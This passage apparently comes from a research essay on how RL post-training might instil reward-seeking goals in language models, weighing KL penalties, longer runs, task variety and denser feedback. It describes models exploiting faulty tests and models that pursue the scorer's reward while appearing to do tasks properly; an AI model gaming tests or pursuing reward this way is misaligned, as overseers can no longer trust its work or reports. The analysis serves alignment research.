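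A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.92 is enough to change odds of 99 to 1 into odds of 1 to 99 under the best policy. The penalty protects a disposition from random drift and small differences in reward better than from a scorer that strongly favours the opposite.

### What would longer runs and denser feedback change?

A run 100 times as long as R1-Zero's could supply up to 66 megabytes, which makes the argument from capacity even weaker. It would also give small differences in reward more time to build up, but it would not separate two goals that always earn the same reward.

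The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. Spotting a faulty loop helps with programming and little else, whereas working out what the scorer rewards can help on any task. Turner's essay allows that a broad range of tasks could reinforce thinking about reward in many ways at once. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, and that learning to work out what the scorer rewards on one kind carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength. That habit then receives about 100 times the reinforcement of a habit that helps with only one kind of task. A policy gradient reinforces a habit in proportion to how often the model samples it, so this could roughly make up for the habit being 100 times rarer at the start.

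The base model's tendencies would still matter but would be easier to overcome. Marks and colleagues also expect that much larger post-training runs will create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making their account noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do.

Denser feedback would lift the one-bit limit, and some of it may already be in use. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks AI companies' RL pipelines include steps where a person gives a model hints until it solves a problem, and the company then trains the model on the result with the hints removed. But dense feedback usually comes from a person or another model, and it can pass on their dispositions along with their skills, as on-policy distillation from misaligned teachers did.

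More bits help identify a goal only if they come from situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. In the programming example, a developer could find the tasks with faulty tests and reward the model for reporting them. The version that wants to complete the task properly would presumably report them, and the change would remove the other version's advantage. But a model that wants reward, and can tell that reporting will earn it, would also report the faults, so the two goals would again earn the same reward.
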